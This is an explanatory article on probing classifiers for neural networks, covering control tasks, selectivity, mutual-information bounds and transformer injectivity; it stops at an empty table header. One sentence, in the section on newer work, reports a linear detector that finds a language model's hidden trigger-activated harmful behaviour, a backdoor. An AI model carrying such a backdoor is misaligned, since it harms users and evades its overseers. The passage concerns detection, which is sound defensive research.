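# What a probe of a neural network should measure: mutual information, description length and distance structure

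## What is a probe, and what is it run on?

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the internal vectors of a neural network. The network itself has usually been trained on a different task, such as filling in missing words, using data without labels for the property. When the probe predicts the property well on new text, researchers have tended to infer that the network had learned to represent it. They have run probes on translation systems, image classifiers and language models for about a decade, but still disagree about what a high score measures.

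### Layers and representations

A language model handles text as vectors, which are lists of numbers. It starts with one vector for each word, and each layer of the network then computes a new vector for every word from the previous set of vectors. A representation is the vector for a word, or for a whole text, at one of these layers. A network with twelve layers therefore has thirteen representations of each word, counting the input vector, and a probe can read any of them.

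The vector at the bottom of the network is normally a type-level embedding, which is the same wherever the word occurs. (A word type is an entry in the vocabulary; a word token is one occurrence of it in a text.) Such a vector cannot distinguish the noun in "she lit the fire" from the verb in "they fire clay pots". A contextual embedding depends on the whole sentence, so the two tokens of *fire* get different vectors. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) illustrated the difference with the word *play* in *Deep contextualized word representations*. In GloVe, a widely used set of type-level embeddings, the nearest neighbours of *play* include both verbs such as *playing* and nouns such as *game*, and most relate to sport. With contextual vectors, a sentence about a baseball play was closest to another about sporting play, while a sentence about a Broadway play was closest to one about actors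 in a successful play.

Those contextual vectors came from ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models), which joins two language models, one that predicts each word from the words before it and one that predicts it from the words after it. Both are recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running state from each word to the next. ELMo has two recurrent layers on top of a type-level layer built from the letters of each word, and each of its vectors has 1,024 numbers.

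BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) is a transformer, a network in which every layer updates each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the others in the text. It is trained to predict the original tokens at a random 15% of positions, most of them hidden, from the words on both sides. The smaller version has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Both were trained on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

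The first probing experiments used earlier networks, but much of the later work on what a probe's score means used ELMo and BERT, which are far smaller than the language models of 2026. Newer models still produce one vector per token per layer, so they can be probed in the same way. Unlike ELMo and BERT, however, most current models generate text from left to right, and a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. A probe given the vector for *fire* in such a model therefore has no information about the next word in the text.

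### Parts of speech and dependency trees

Probing began mostly with grammar, because linguists had already labelled large collections of sentences. A part-of-speech tag names the grammatical class of a word in its sentence. The Penn Treebank, a collection of English text that includes *Wall Street Journal* articles, uses 45 tags, with separate ones for singular and plural nouns. Universal Dependencies, a scheme meant to work across languages, uses 17. *Universal Dependencies v2* (Nivre, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2020) describes collections in 90 languages that follow the scheme.

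In a dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to a single head, the word it depends on. *Counting trees* (2025), a study of syntax in speech and writing, uses the sentence "She stayed while I lit the fire", whose root is *stayed*. The tree distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. The last column below gives this distance for *fire*.

| Word | Part of speech | Head | Tree distance to *fire* |
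|---|---|---|---|
| She | pronoun | stayed | 3 |
| stayed | verb | (root) | 2 |
| while | subordinating conjunction | lit | 2 |
| I | pronoun | lit | 2 |
| lit | verb | stayed | 1 |
| the | determiner | fire | 1 |
| fire | noun | lit | 0 |

The distance between two words in the tree can differ from their distance in the sentence. *Stayed* and *while* are next to each other in the sentence but two edges apart in the tree, because the path between them runs through *lit*. *Stayed* and *lit* are three positions apart in the sentence but share an edge in the tree. The structural probe tests whether the geometry of the word vectors reflects these tree distances.

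### One experiment, step by step

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ran the standard part-of-speech experiment on the first layer of ELMo. They took 39,832 training sentences from the Penn Treebank, in which every word has a part-of-speech tag. They ran the sentences through ELMo with its weights frozen, so the experiment could not change the network, and kept the first-layer vector of each word. They then trained the probe to predict each word's tag from its vector, without seeing the word itself or its neighbours. Finally, they scored the probe on sentences it had not been trained on.

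The network is frozen while the probe is trained so that the probe tests the representations the network already had. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) point out in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that if the network keeps learning during the experiment, it can rearrange its representations to suit the probing task.

The simplest probe in common use is linear. For a vector $h$ it computes

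$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

where $A$ is a matrix with one row of weights per tag and $b$ holds one constant per tag. Each row turns the vector into a weighted sum, the score of its tag. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides them by their total, which yields probabilities that add up to one. The probe's answer is the tag with the highest probability. With 45 tags and vectors of 1,024 numbers, training has to set about 46,000 values.

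A probe with one hidden layer, the smallest kind of multilayer perceptron (MLP), computes

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

where $g$ replaces every negative number with zero (the formula leaves out the constants). A linear probe can only add up evidence from the separate numbers in the vector. The hidden layer also lets the probe respond to combinations of them. At the 1,000 hidden units that Hewitt and Liang took as their default, the probe has more than a million weights; it can imitate any linear probe for 45 tags and can do a great deal else. The set of functions from which training may choose a probe is the probe family, and "all linear classifiers" is the most common one.

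The linear probe correctly tagged 97.2% of words in held-out sentences, and the probe with a hidden layer tagged 97.3%. Peters and colleagues had earlier reached 97.3% with a linear classifier on ELMo's first layer and 96.8% on its second. The best purpose-built tagger in their comparison reached 97.8%.

These figures are less impressive when compared with what a probe can score on type-level embeddings. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) trained the same probe on a model's contextual vectors and on its type-level layer alone, and reported F1, a score that penalises both missed labels and false ones. For part-of-speech tags, the probe scored 90.4 on ELMo's type-level layer and 96.7 on the full model; for the larger BERT, the scores were 88.1 and 96.9. Most English words have one usual tag, so knowing the word is enough to guess it. Context made more difference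 when the probe had to name the grammatical relation between a word and its head, where the score rose from 80.4 to 93.9 for ELMo and from 80.2 to 95.4 for BERT.

The held-out sentences are new to the probe, but most of the word types in them are not, so a probe that can identify a word from its vector can output the tag it learned for that word. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks, which assign a random tag to each word type, to measure how well a probe can do this way.

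### Entropy and cross-entropy

Accuracy measures only how often the probe's top-ranked tag is right. Several of the rival definitions use a measure from information theory that also reflects how confident the probe was.

The entropy of a label is its average uncertainty in bits:

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Suppose that in a toy language half of all words are nouns, a quarter are verbs, an eighth are determiners and an eighth are something else. The entropy of the tag is then ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits. Someone sending the tags of a long text in binary can write 0 for a noun, 10 for a verb, 110 for a determiner and 111 for the rest. The message will average 1.75 digits per word, equal to the entropy, and no code can average fewer if the tags are independent.

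Cross-entropy is the average cost when the sender builds the code from a model's probabilities $q$ and the labels follow the true ones:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 q(y)$$

A model that gives each of the four classes a probability of ¼ leads to a code with two binary digits per word, so its cross-entropy is 2 bits. This is a quarter of a bit more than the entropy because the model's probabilities are wrong. Cross-entropy can equal the entropy but never fall below it.

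A probe uses a word's vector to assign a probability to each possible tag, and its loss for that word is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the correct tag. The loss is 0.15 bits at a probability of 0.9, 0.97 bits at 0.51, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. The first two cases count the same for accuracy, since the correct tag has the highest probability in both. Training a probe normally means minimising the average loss.

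If a probe for the toy language needs 0.25 bits per word, access to the vectors has reduced the original 1.75 bits by 1.5. A better probe might achieve a larger reduction with the same vectors. Mutual information is the largest possible reduction when there is no limit on how the vectors are read.

### From image networks to language models

Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to two 2015 papers that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from type-level embeddings, and to a 2016 study of a translation system. The name came from work on images. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers to successive layers of an image network and compared these "probes" to thermometers placed at many points. In ResNet-50, which classifies photographs, the probe's error fell almost steadily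 with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block of layers.

Alain and Bengio noted that it seems puzzling for probes to do better on higher layers, since each layer computes its output only from the layer below and so cannot add information about the category. They attributed the improvement to the layers reworking the information into a form that a linear classifier can use. As an illustration, they compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw computer data. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would warn a person about the lion in time.

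*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) introduced ten tasks for probing sentence embeddings, which represent a whole sentence as one vector. The tasks include predicting the length of the sentence, the depth of its parse tree and the tense of its main verb, and each has 100,000 training sentences. A probe could tell present from past tense with 90.5% accuracy from a network trained to translate English into German, and with 89.2% from the same network with random weights. Guessing would have given 50%. The random network scored well above that because it received ordinary word embeddings as input, and these carry tense. Training on translation added very little to the tense score.

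By 2019 researchers were probing BERT. Tenney, Das and Pavlick gave probes access to more and more of its layers and recorded where the scores improved. Scores improved earliest for parts of speech, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran separate programs for these tasks in roughly the same order. They warned that finding a pattern does not show how the model uses it.

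Researchers still use this recipe on newer models. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies it, including the control task, to part-of-speech tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents the linear probe and the MLP probe as the standard forms. As an example of a useful probe, it describes a linear detector run on the vectors of a language model in which a trigger in the prompt sets off a hidden harmful behaviour. The detector ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time.

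### Four readings of a good score

Early papers described a successful probe as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, and Belinkov complains that they often didn't define these words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an essay that accompanied Hewitt and Liang's paper, says that an experiment can test whether a given probe family, trained in a given way on given data, can find features in the vectors that predict the property better than a baseline does on held-out examples. The outcome depends on the probe and the data as well as on the network. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the same difficulty has returned under new names in research on current models.

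Researchers have proposed four things that a good score might show. The first is that the vectors contain information about the property, however hard it is to extract. The second is that a limited model, such as a linear classifier, can use that information. The third is that extracting the property takes little effort, so that a simple probe or a few labelled examples are enough. The fourth is that the vectors have a particular geometry, for instance that the distances between them follow the distances in a parse tree.

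The choice of measure changes the conclusion even for Alain and Bengio's image network. The last block of ResNet-50 cannot contain more information about the category than the raw pixels do, but a linear classifier can use almost none of the information in the pixels and a great deal of what is in the last block.

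## How can a probe score well without the model representing the property?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so part of its skill may come from the labels and not from the network. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation is lossless, meaning that the sentence can be reconstructed from it, a sufficiently expressive probe (one from a large enough probe family) can learn any task from the vectors that it could have learned from the sentence, given enough training data. Their companion essay, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to a camera. Engineers can train a classifier to label the photographs, but nobody concludes that the camera has learned to classify images. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, point out that neuroscientists have the same worry about brain recordings and call it "decoding from the retina". A good enough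 decoder could identify objects from the signals in the retina, although the retina does not recognise objects.

The essay illustrates the problem with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. Suppose a network represents R words and S words with the same symbol. A probe that reads only this symbol cannot separate them. If the representation also identifies the word, the probe can learn from its labels which words are R and which are S. It will then tag those words correctly, even though the network has never grouped them that way.

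Early evidence that this might happen in practice came from an untrained network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained probes with one hidden layer on several recurrent networks, including one with random weights. With all the labelled data, the probe on the random network came within about three percentage points of the probe on the best trained network at tagging parts of speech. With 1% of the data, it did worse than assigning each word its most frequent tag.

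Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of data memorises combinations of neighbouring words together with their tags. They tested this by training probes to predict a nearby word from a vector, and probes on the random networks did better than probes on any trained network. The trained networks preserved less information about nearby words, so recovering word identities could not explain why probes on them were better at tagging. This comparison does not show how much a probe on a trained network could achieve by memorising, which control tasks measure.

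### Building a control task

To build a control task for part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word type, using the tags' real frequencies. They then give every token in the corpus the tag drawn for its type. If they draw the preposition tag for *fire*, they label it a preposition both in "she lit the fire" and in "they fire clay pots". They train a new probe from the same family to predict these random tags from the same vectors, and score it on held-out sentences.

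These tags are random, so no network can have learned them during its own training. A probe can still learn them by identifying which word a vector represents and memorizing that word's tag. It has to memorize each word's tag separately, because the tag of *fire* doesn't help predict the tag of *flame*.

Even a perfect memory cannot supply the tag of a word that never occurred in the training sentences. If $u$ is the share of held-out tokens whose types are new, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing on those tokens, the ceiling is

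$$(1-u) + u\,c$$

With 3% new words and guesses that are right 13% of the time, for example, the ceiling would be 97.4%.

It matters that the random label belongs to the word type. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) instead shuffled the labels across examples in a three-way task, using 13 current language models. Probe accuracy fell from between 69% and 91% on the real labels to about 33%, or chance. Shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to new examples, so even a probe that could memorise an enormous amount would score at chance. The test can show that the real labels matter, but not how much the probe can memorise.

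Other tasks need other random rules. For predicting a word's head in the dependency tree, Hewitt and Liang randomly assign each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), which probes the Pythia language models, extends the idea to numerical properties such as the probability of a word sequence by drawing a random target for each distinct sequence. Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence, since whole sentences rarely recur. A similar difficulty arises in *Excess Separability* (2026), which tests whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training. It requires both a random-label control and a comparison with the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets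 of questions being compared.

### Selectivity

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo with sentences from the Penn Treebank. For predicting syntactic heads, they used a bilinear probe in place of the linear one, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a matrix.

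| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Head of each word | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Head of each word | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Head of each word | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

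Adding a hidden layer to the part-of-speech probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real task may come from the probe's greater expressiveness and be weak evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorised many of the random tags, correctly predicting them for 71% of the words.

The results for heads are harder to interpret. The probe with one hidden layer learned the random rules slightly better than the grammar, but it predicted real heads 3.3 points more accurately than the bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang infer that ELMo encodes some information about syntax trees that a bilinear function cannot extract, and accept that a researcher might prefer the less selective probe for that reason.

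Low selectivity shows that a probe could have memorised its answers, but not that it did. Hewitt and Liang looked for direct signs of this in the errors of ten linear probes and ten with a hidden layer. The probes with a hidden layer were better at telling adjectives from nouns inside noun phrases, but they often tagged *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the treebank tags it as singular. Hewitt and Liang hypothesise that these probes detect the plural ending and the proper name separately and combine them into a category that the network may not have formed.

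### Which limits on the probe helped

Most researchers who used large probes already constrained them in some way, and Hewitt and Liang tested whether the usual methods raise selectivity. For part-of-speech tags, shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked best. Accuracy on the real tags barely changed, at 97.2%, while accuracy on the random ones fell to 80.6%, which raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Similarly, making the linear probe reduce each vector to ten numbers before scoring the tags raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0.

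Training on fewer sentences also helped with part-of-speech tags, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of words. It did not work for heads, because accuracy on the real task dropped too far. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was more useful for heads. At a suitable strength, it raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

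Dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers to zero during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it did not reliably help the larger probes. Setting 40% of the numbers to zero lowered the selectivity of part-of-speech probes from 4.5 to 4.1 with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. It did make the linear and bilinear probes more selective. Stopping training early made little difference for part-of-speech tags.

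Researchers normally use dropout to reduce overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. Memorising words' tags does not cause that gap, because the same words appear in the new data with the same tags. A probe can therefore pass the usual test for overfitting and still rely heavily on memorisation.

### The case against control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agreed that probing needs baselines but objected to control tasks and to choosing probes by selectivity. One objection is that the control task is trivial, because the best possible solver is a lookup table with no learned weights. The table returns the tag a word had in training and guesses the most common tag for any new word. Hewitt and Liang would probably agree, since their ceiling is the accuracy of such a table and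 they wanted a task that only memorising could solve.

A related point has more force. In a control task a word like *love* is always a noun or always a verb, so the task contains none of the ambiguity of real language. The control score is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the real score comes from memorising. Zhang and Bowman's table of most frequent tags shows roughly how far word identity alone can go on the real tags of the Penn Treebank, and it scored 89.9%. A probe that reaches 97% on ELMo must be using something about the context as well, even if its control score is 93%. (That context need not be anything the network learned, because a random network's vectors also contain traces of the neighbouring words.)

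Pimentel and colleagues also ask why a probe should be penalised for memorising, when people have to learn the words of their language one by one. Choosing the most selective probe favours one that memorises poorly. This objection counts more against maximising selectivity for its own sake than against Hewitt and Liang's approach, which was to look for probes that were both selective and accurate. Their probe with 10 hidden units lost 12 points of accuracy on the random tags but only 0.1 on the real ones, so the extra capacity for memorising contributed almost nothing on this task.

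Pimentel and colleagues' most basic objection is that control tasks rest on a false dichotomy between the representation encoding linguistic structure and the probe having "just learned the task". In their view, asking what a representation encodes means asking how much information it contains about the property. A probe can only extract information that is there, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. They apply this to the *Systems* errors as well, and conclude that researchers should use better probes to avoid being misled.

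Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, replied that the dichotomy holds even in information-theoretic terms. With $Y$ for the label and $R$ for the representation, they split the probe's cross-entropy into three parts:

$$H(p, q) = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The first part is the entropy of the label, and the second is the mutual information between label and representation. The last, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of extra bits that the probe needs because its probabilities are wrong. Suppose a language has four tags with an entropy of 1.75 bits, as in the earlier example of nouns, verbs, determiners and other words. A probe has a loss of 0.25 bits if the representation contains 1.5 bits of information about the tag and the probe's probabilities are exactly right. It has the same loss if the representation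 contains 1.7 bits and errors in the probe's probabilities add 0.2 bits. We therefore cannot tell from the loss alone whether one representation contains more information than another or its probe is just more accurate at using what is there.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't fully capture Hewitt and Liang's concern. A word's identity is information about its tag, so a vector that only identifies the word has high mutual information with the tag. A probe that memorises a tag for each word is using that information, which is legitimate if mutual information is the standard. Objecting to memorisation makes sense only if representing a property requires more than containing information about it.

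### Accessible structure

The strongest reply to Pimentel and colleagues is *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which accepts their mathematics but argues that estimating mutual information "is not the goal of probing". If a system gave every sentence its own serial number, the number would have as much mutual information with any property of the sentence as BERT's vectors do, but it would be far less useful. Hewitt and colleagues want to know which properties a network makes accessible to a given family of functions.

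Pimentel and colleagues had already conceded that BERT might make syntactic information easier to extract, and urged researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. In a follow-up, *Pareto Probing* (2020), Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues agree that choosing probes purely for performance reveals something about the sentence and nothing about the representation. They also show that choosing purely for simplicity is no better, because the simplest probes did best on one-hot vectors, which have one position per word type and contain no context. Ivanova and colleagues add that a linear probe may be a poor model of what the network can use, because most steps between its layers are nonlinear.

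If the aim is to measure accessible structure, conditional probing can control for word identity without penalising memorisation. It trains one probe on a type-level embedding of the word and another on the same embedding together with the representation under study, then subtracts the first score from the second. Both probes can memorise any number of words, and the difference measures only what the representation adds to the embedding.

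Later experiments weakened Hewitt and Liang's claim that only the probe itself can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the part-of-speech control task on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A probe with hidden layers reached 69.6% accuracy on the trained model and 45.7% on the random one, while a linear probe reached 48.8% and 35.8%. Neither model contains the task's random tags, but the probe has to identify a word before it can recall the tag, and some vectors make words easier to identify than others. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe.

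This also undermines Zhu and Rudzicz's conclusion that selectivity is nearly equivalent to the baseline Pimentel and colleagues preferred, which replaces each vector with one that depends only on the word type. Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation treats the random labels as independent of the representation, which cannot be right if the vectors reveal the word. In their experiments, with more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two measures were only 0.09 to 0.16 (1 would mean they ranked the probes in the same order).

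Selectivity is most reliable for comparing probe families on the same vectors, as Hewitt and Liang did with the linear probe and the larger ones. When the vectors differ, as between two layers of ELMo, a difference in selectivity may only mean that words are easier to identify in one layer. A control task also tests for only one shortcut, the use of word identity. A researcher who wants to know whether the network has sorted words into nouns and verbs has to rule that shortcut out, but one who wants to measure the total information in the vectors can allow it and should use the most accurate probe.

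## What follows if a probe measures mutual information?

Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe should estimate mutual information, the total information that a vector contains about a property. With $T$ for a word's tag and $R$ for its vector, it is

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the entropy of the tag. The conditional entropy $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the tag that remains for a reader who knows the vector and the true probability of every tag given that vector. If the tags of a toy language have an entropy of 1.75 bits and the vectors leave 0.05 bits of uncertainty, the vectors contain 1.70 bits of information about the tag.

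### From a probe's loss to a bound

Nobody knows the true probabilities for a real language, so nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly. A probe offers a substitute. For each vector $r$ it assigns a probability $q(t \mid r)$ to each tag, while the true probability is $p(t \mid r)$. The loss on one word splits into two parts:

$$-\log_2 q(t \mid r) = -\log_2 p(t \mid r) + \log_2 \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}$$

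Averaged over all words, the first part is the conditional entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the probe's error. The probe's average loss, its cross-entropy, is therefore

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T \mid R) + \mathbb{E}_r\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid r)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid r)\big)$$

The divergence is never negative, so the loss can only overstate the uncertainty that remains. Subtracting the loss from $H(T)$ gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

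$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Suppose a linear probe on the toy language has a loss of 0.40 bits and a large multilayer probe has a loss of 0.15. The linear probe shows that the vectors contain at least 1.35 bits about the tag, and the large one shows that they contain at least 1.60. Both are correct, but the second is closer to the real figure of 1.70. No probe, however complex, can exceed 1.70, so a researcher who wants the best estimate should use the probe with the lowest loss. For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing simple or selective probes.

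The argument holds only if the researcher measures the loss on new text, because a probe that has memorised its training sentences can have a loss on them below the true uncertainty. The "best" probe must also mean the one with the lowest loss, which is not always the one with the highest accuracy.

### Why a network contains as much syntax as the sentence

The definition has a consequence that Pimentel and colleagues call "simple, but stunning". It follows from the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory: for any function $f$,

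$$I(T;R) \geq I(T;f(R))$$

Anyone who has $R$ can compute $f(R)$, so receiving $f(R)$ cannot reduce their uncertainty further. Let $S$ be a sentence and $\mathrm{BERT}(S)$ the vectors that BERT computes for it.

1. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence alone, so they are a function of $S$. The inequality gives $I(T;S) \geq I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S))$.
2. Assume that no two sentences produce the same vectors. Each set of vectors then comes from exactly one sentence, so there is an inverse function that turns the vectors back into the sentence. It might be nothing better than an enormous lookup table.
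3. The inverse is also a function, so the inequality applies to it too. The vectors contain at least as much information about the tag as the recovered sentence, and the recovered sentence is $S$. Hence $I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \geq I(T;S)$.
4. Each quantity is at least as large as the other, so they are equal.

Pimentel and colleagues make a stronger assumption, that each word vector is unique to its sentence and position. A single vector then identifies the whole sentence, so the result holds for one word's vector as well as for the full set.

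The only property of BERT that the proof uses is that different inputs get different vectors. Every layer of any network with this property, even one with random weights, therefore contains the same amount of information about parts of speech, so mutual information can't distinguish between such layers or models. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and conclude that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations".

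The tie arises because mutual information stays the same under any reversible scrambling of a network's vectors. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, want a probe's result to stay the same under some rearrangements but not all. They prove that, under standard conditions, if two models give the same output scores, their final-layer vectors differ only by an invertible linear map and possibly a shift. That difference should not affect a sound probe family. The family of all continuous functions meets this requirement, but they argue that its success may mostly reflect the probe's own capacity to learn. They therefore also require the family to have a fixed, finite number of adjustable weights. The only families that meet both requirements are polynomials up to a chosen degree, and linear probes are the simplest useful case.

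Lee and Kondor object that the result may have little to do with the representation, though they do not dispute that a bigger probe gives a better estimate of mutual information. The theorem strongly supports their objection.

### Do different sentences ever share a vector?

The argument depends on the assumption in step 2. Pimentel and colleagues call it mild, because there are infinitely more possible vectors than possible sentences, and vectors drawn at random would never coincide. That shows that a network could give every sentence its own vector, but not that a real one does. A network whose weights are all zero gives every sentence the same vector. Several parts of a transformer, such as its normalisation steps, also give the same output for many different inputs when taken separately.

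In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that left-to-right transformers are injective with probability one, meaning that different prompts have different last-token vectors, both before and after training. For any two different prompts, the distance between their last-token vectors is a real-analytic function of the network's weights. Real-analyticity is a strong form of smoothness, and it implies that the distance is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of making the prompts collide. Training does not change this, because a step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but cannot squash a region with volume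 into one with no volume.

Someone could still build by hand a network with collisions, for instance by giving two vocabulary items the same input vector. *Language Models are Injective* also doesn't cover BERT, the model the theorem was originally about, because BERT reads in both directions.

Moreover, the stronger assumption about single words is false for left-to-right models, because later words do not affect a token's vector. *Man* has the same vector in "The old man sat" and "The old man the boats", though it is a noun in the first and a verb in the second. The vectors of the whole sentence still determine the sentence, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) points out, but the vector of one word determines only the words up to that point. A probe that reads one vector at a time from a current language model can therefore have less information about the tag than the sentence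 contains.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions, counting any two last-token vectors less than 0.000001 apart as a collision. They compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token in the vocabulary, and found no collisions among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model.

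Nikolaou and colleagues recover the prompt with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the vectors at every position of a layer. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed vector, then keeps that token and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. The last vector alone also determines the prompt, but they leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

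The proof assumes exact numbers, but real networks compute with rounded ones. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tests how much rounding it takes to break the result. With prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts, Llama and Qwen models had no collisions at their normal 16-bit precision, or after von Strauss rounded the vectors to 8 bits. Rounding them to 4 bits leaves at most 16 possible values for each number, which merges vectors that are close together. This produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit weights, but that is a less demanding test, because a network with rounded weights can still produce precise vectors.

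Long, repetitive inputs can become indistinguishable to a model even without extra rounding. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that the vectors for a sequence with and without one extra repeat of its last token become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the network's information about position fades with distance. At some length the difference is too small for the number format, and the model can no longer respond differently to the two inputs. They link this to errors by Gemini 1.5, a Google model from 2024. When they asked it for the last element of a long string of ones ending in a zero, it began to answer "one" at about 300 elements.

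These exceptions hardly affect the theorem for ordinary text. A collision loses information about a tag only if the colliding words have different tags, and with 16 possible tags it can lose at most 4 bits per affected word. If one word in a thousand shared its vector with another, the equality would be off by at most 0.004 bits per word on average, which is far less than the differences that probing experiments report.

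According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), transformers are invertible for the inputs that real text produces but not for arbitrary input vectors, which is why the proof can hold even though some of their parts are many-to-one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the proof to a model's output probabilities for the next token. In exact arithmetic, those probabilities also determine the prompt, so by the standard of mutual information they contain all of its syntax.

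### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline for their estimates. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks keep the vectors and replace the labels with random ones. Pimentel and colleagues instead keep the real labels and use a control function $c$ to replace each vector with something that contains less information. The functions they chose remove the context by mapping each vector to the word it stands for and then looking up a type-level embedding of that word.

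The gain is the information that the original vector has beyond the reduced one:

$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

The gain cannot be negative, by the data-processing inequality. It equals the conditional mutual information $I(T;R \mid c(R))$, which is how much further $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$ once $c(R)$ is known.

If $R$ contains everything in the sentence and $c(R)$ contains only the word, the gain is the information that the sentence provides about the word's tag beyond the word itself. This measures how much English tags depend on context. By the theorem, it would be the same for any other network without collisions, so even the gain reveals nothing specific to BERT.

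In practice a researcher trains one probe on the original vectors and another on the type-level embeddings, and subtracts the first loss from the second. Each loss includes its own probe's error:

$$\text{estimated gain} = \mathcal{G} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{control}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}}$$

A single probe's loss gives a lower bound on information, but the difference between two probes' losses can be too high or too low, depending on which probe is further from the true probabilities.

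### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages, in eleven languages from Universal Dependencies. Their main control was fastText, type-level embeddings trained separately for each language on much more text than the labelled collections contain. In keeping with their argument, they looked for the strongest probes. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural networks with different numbers of layers, hidden sizes and dropout rates, kept the one with the lowest validation loss and measured its test loss.

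In the first of two tasks, the probe predicted a word's part of speech from its vector. In the second, it received the vectors of a word and its head and predicted the label of the dependency between them, such as subject or object. The table gives the results in bits per word, with each gain computed from the rounded losses.

| Language | Training words | Entropy of tag | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency label |
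|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
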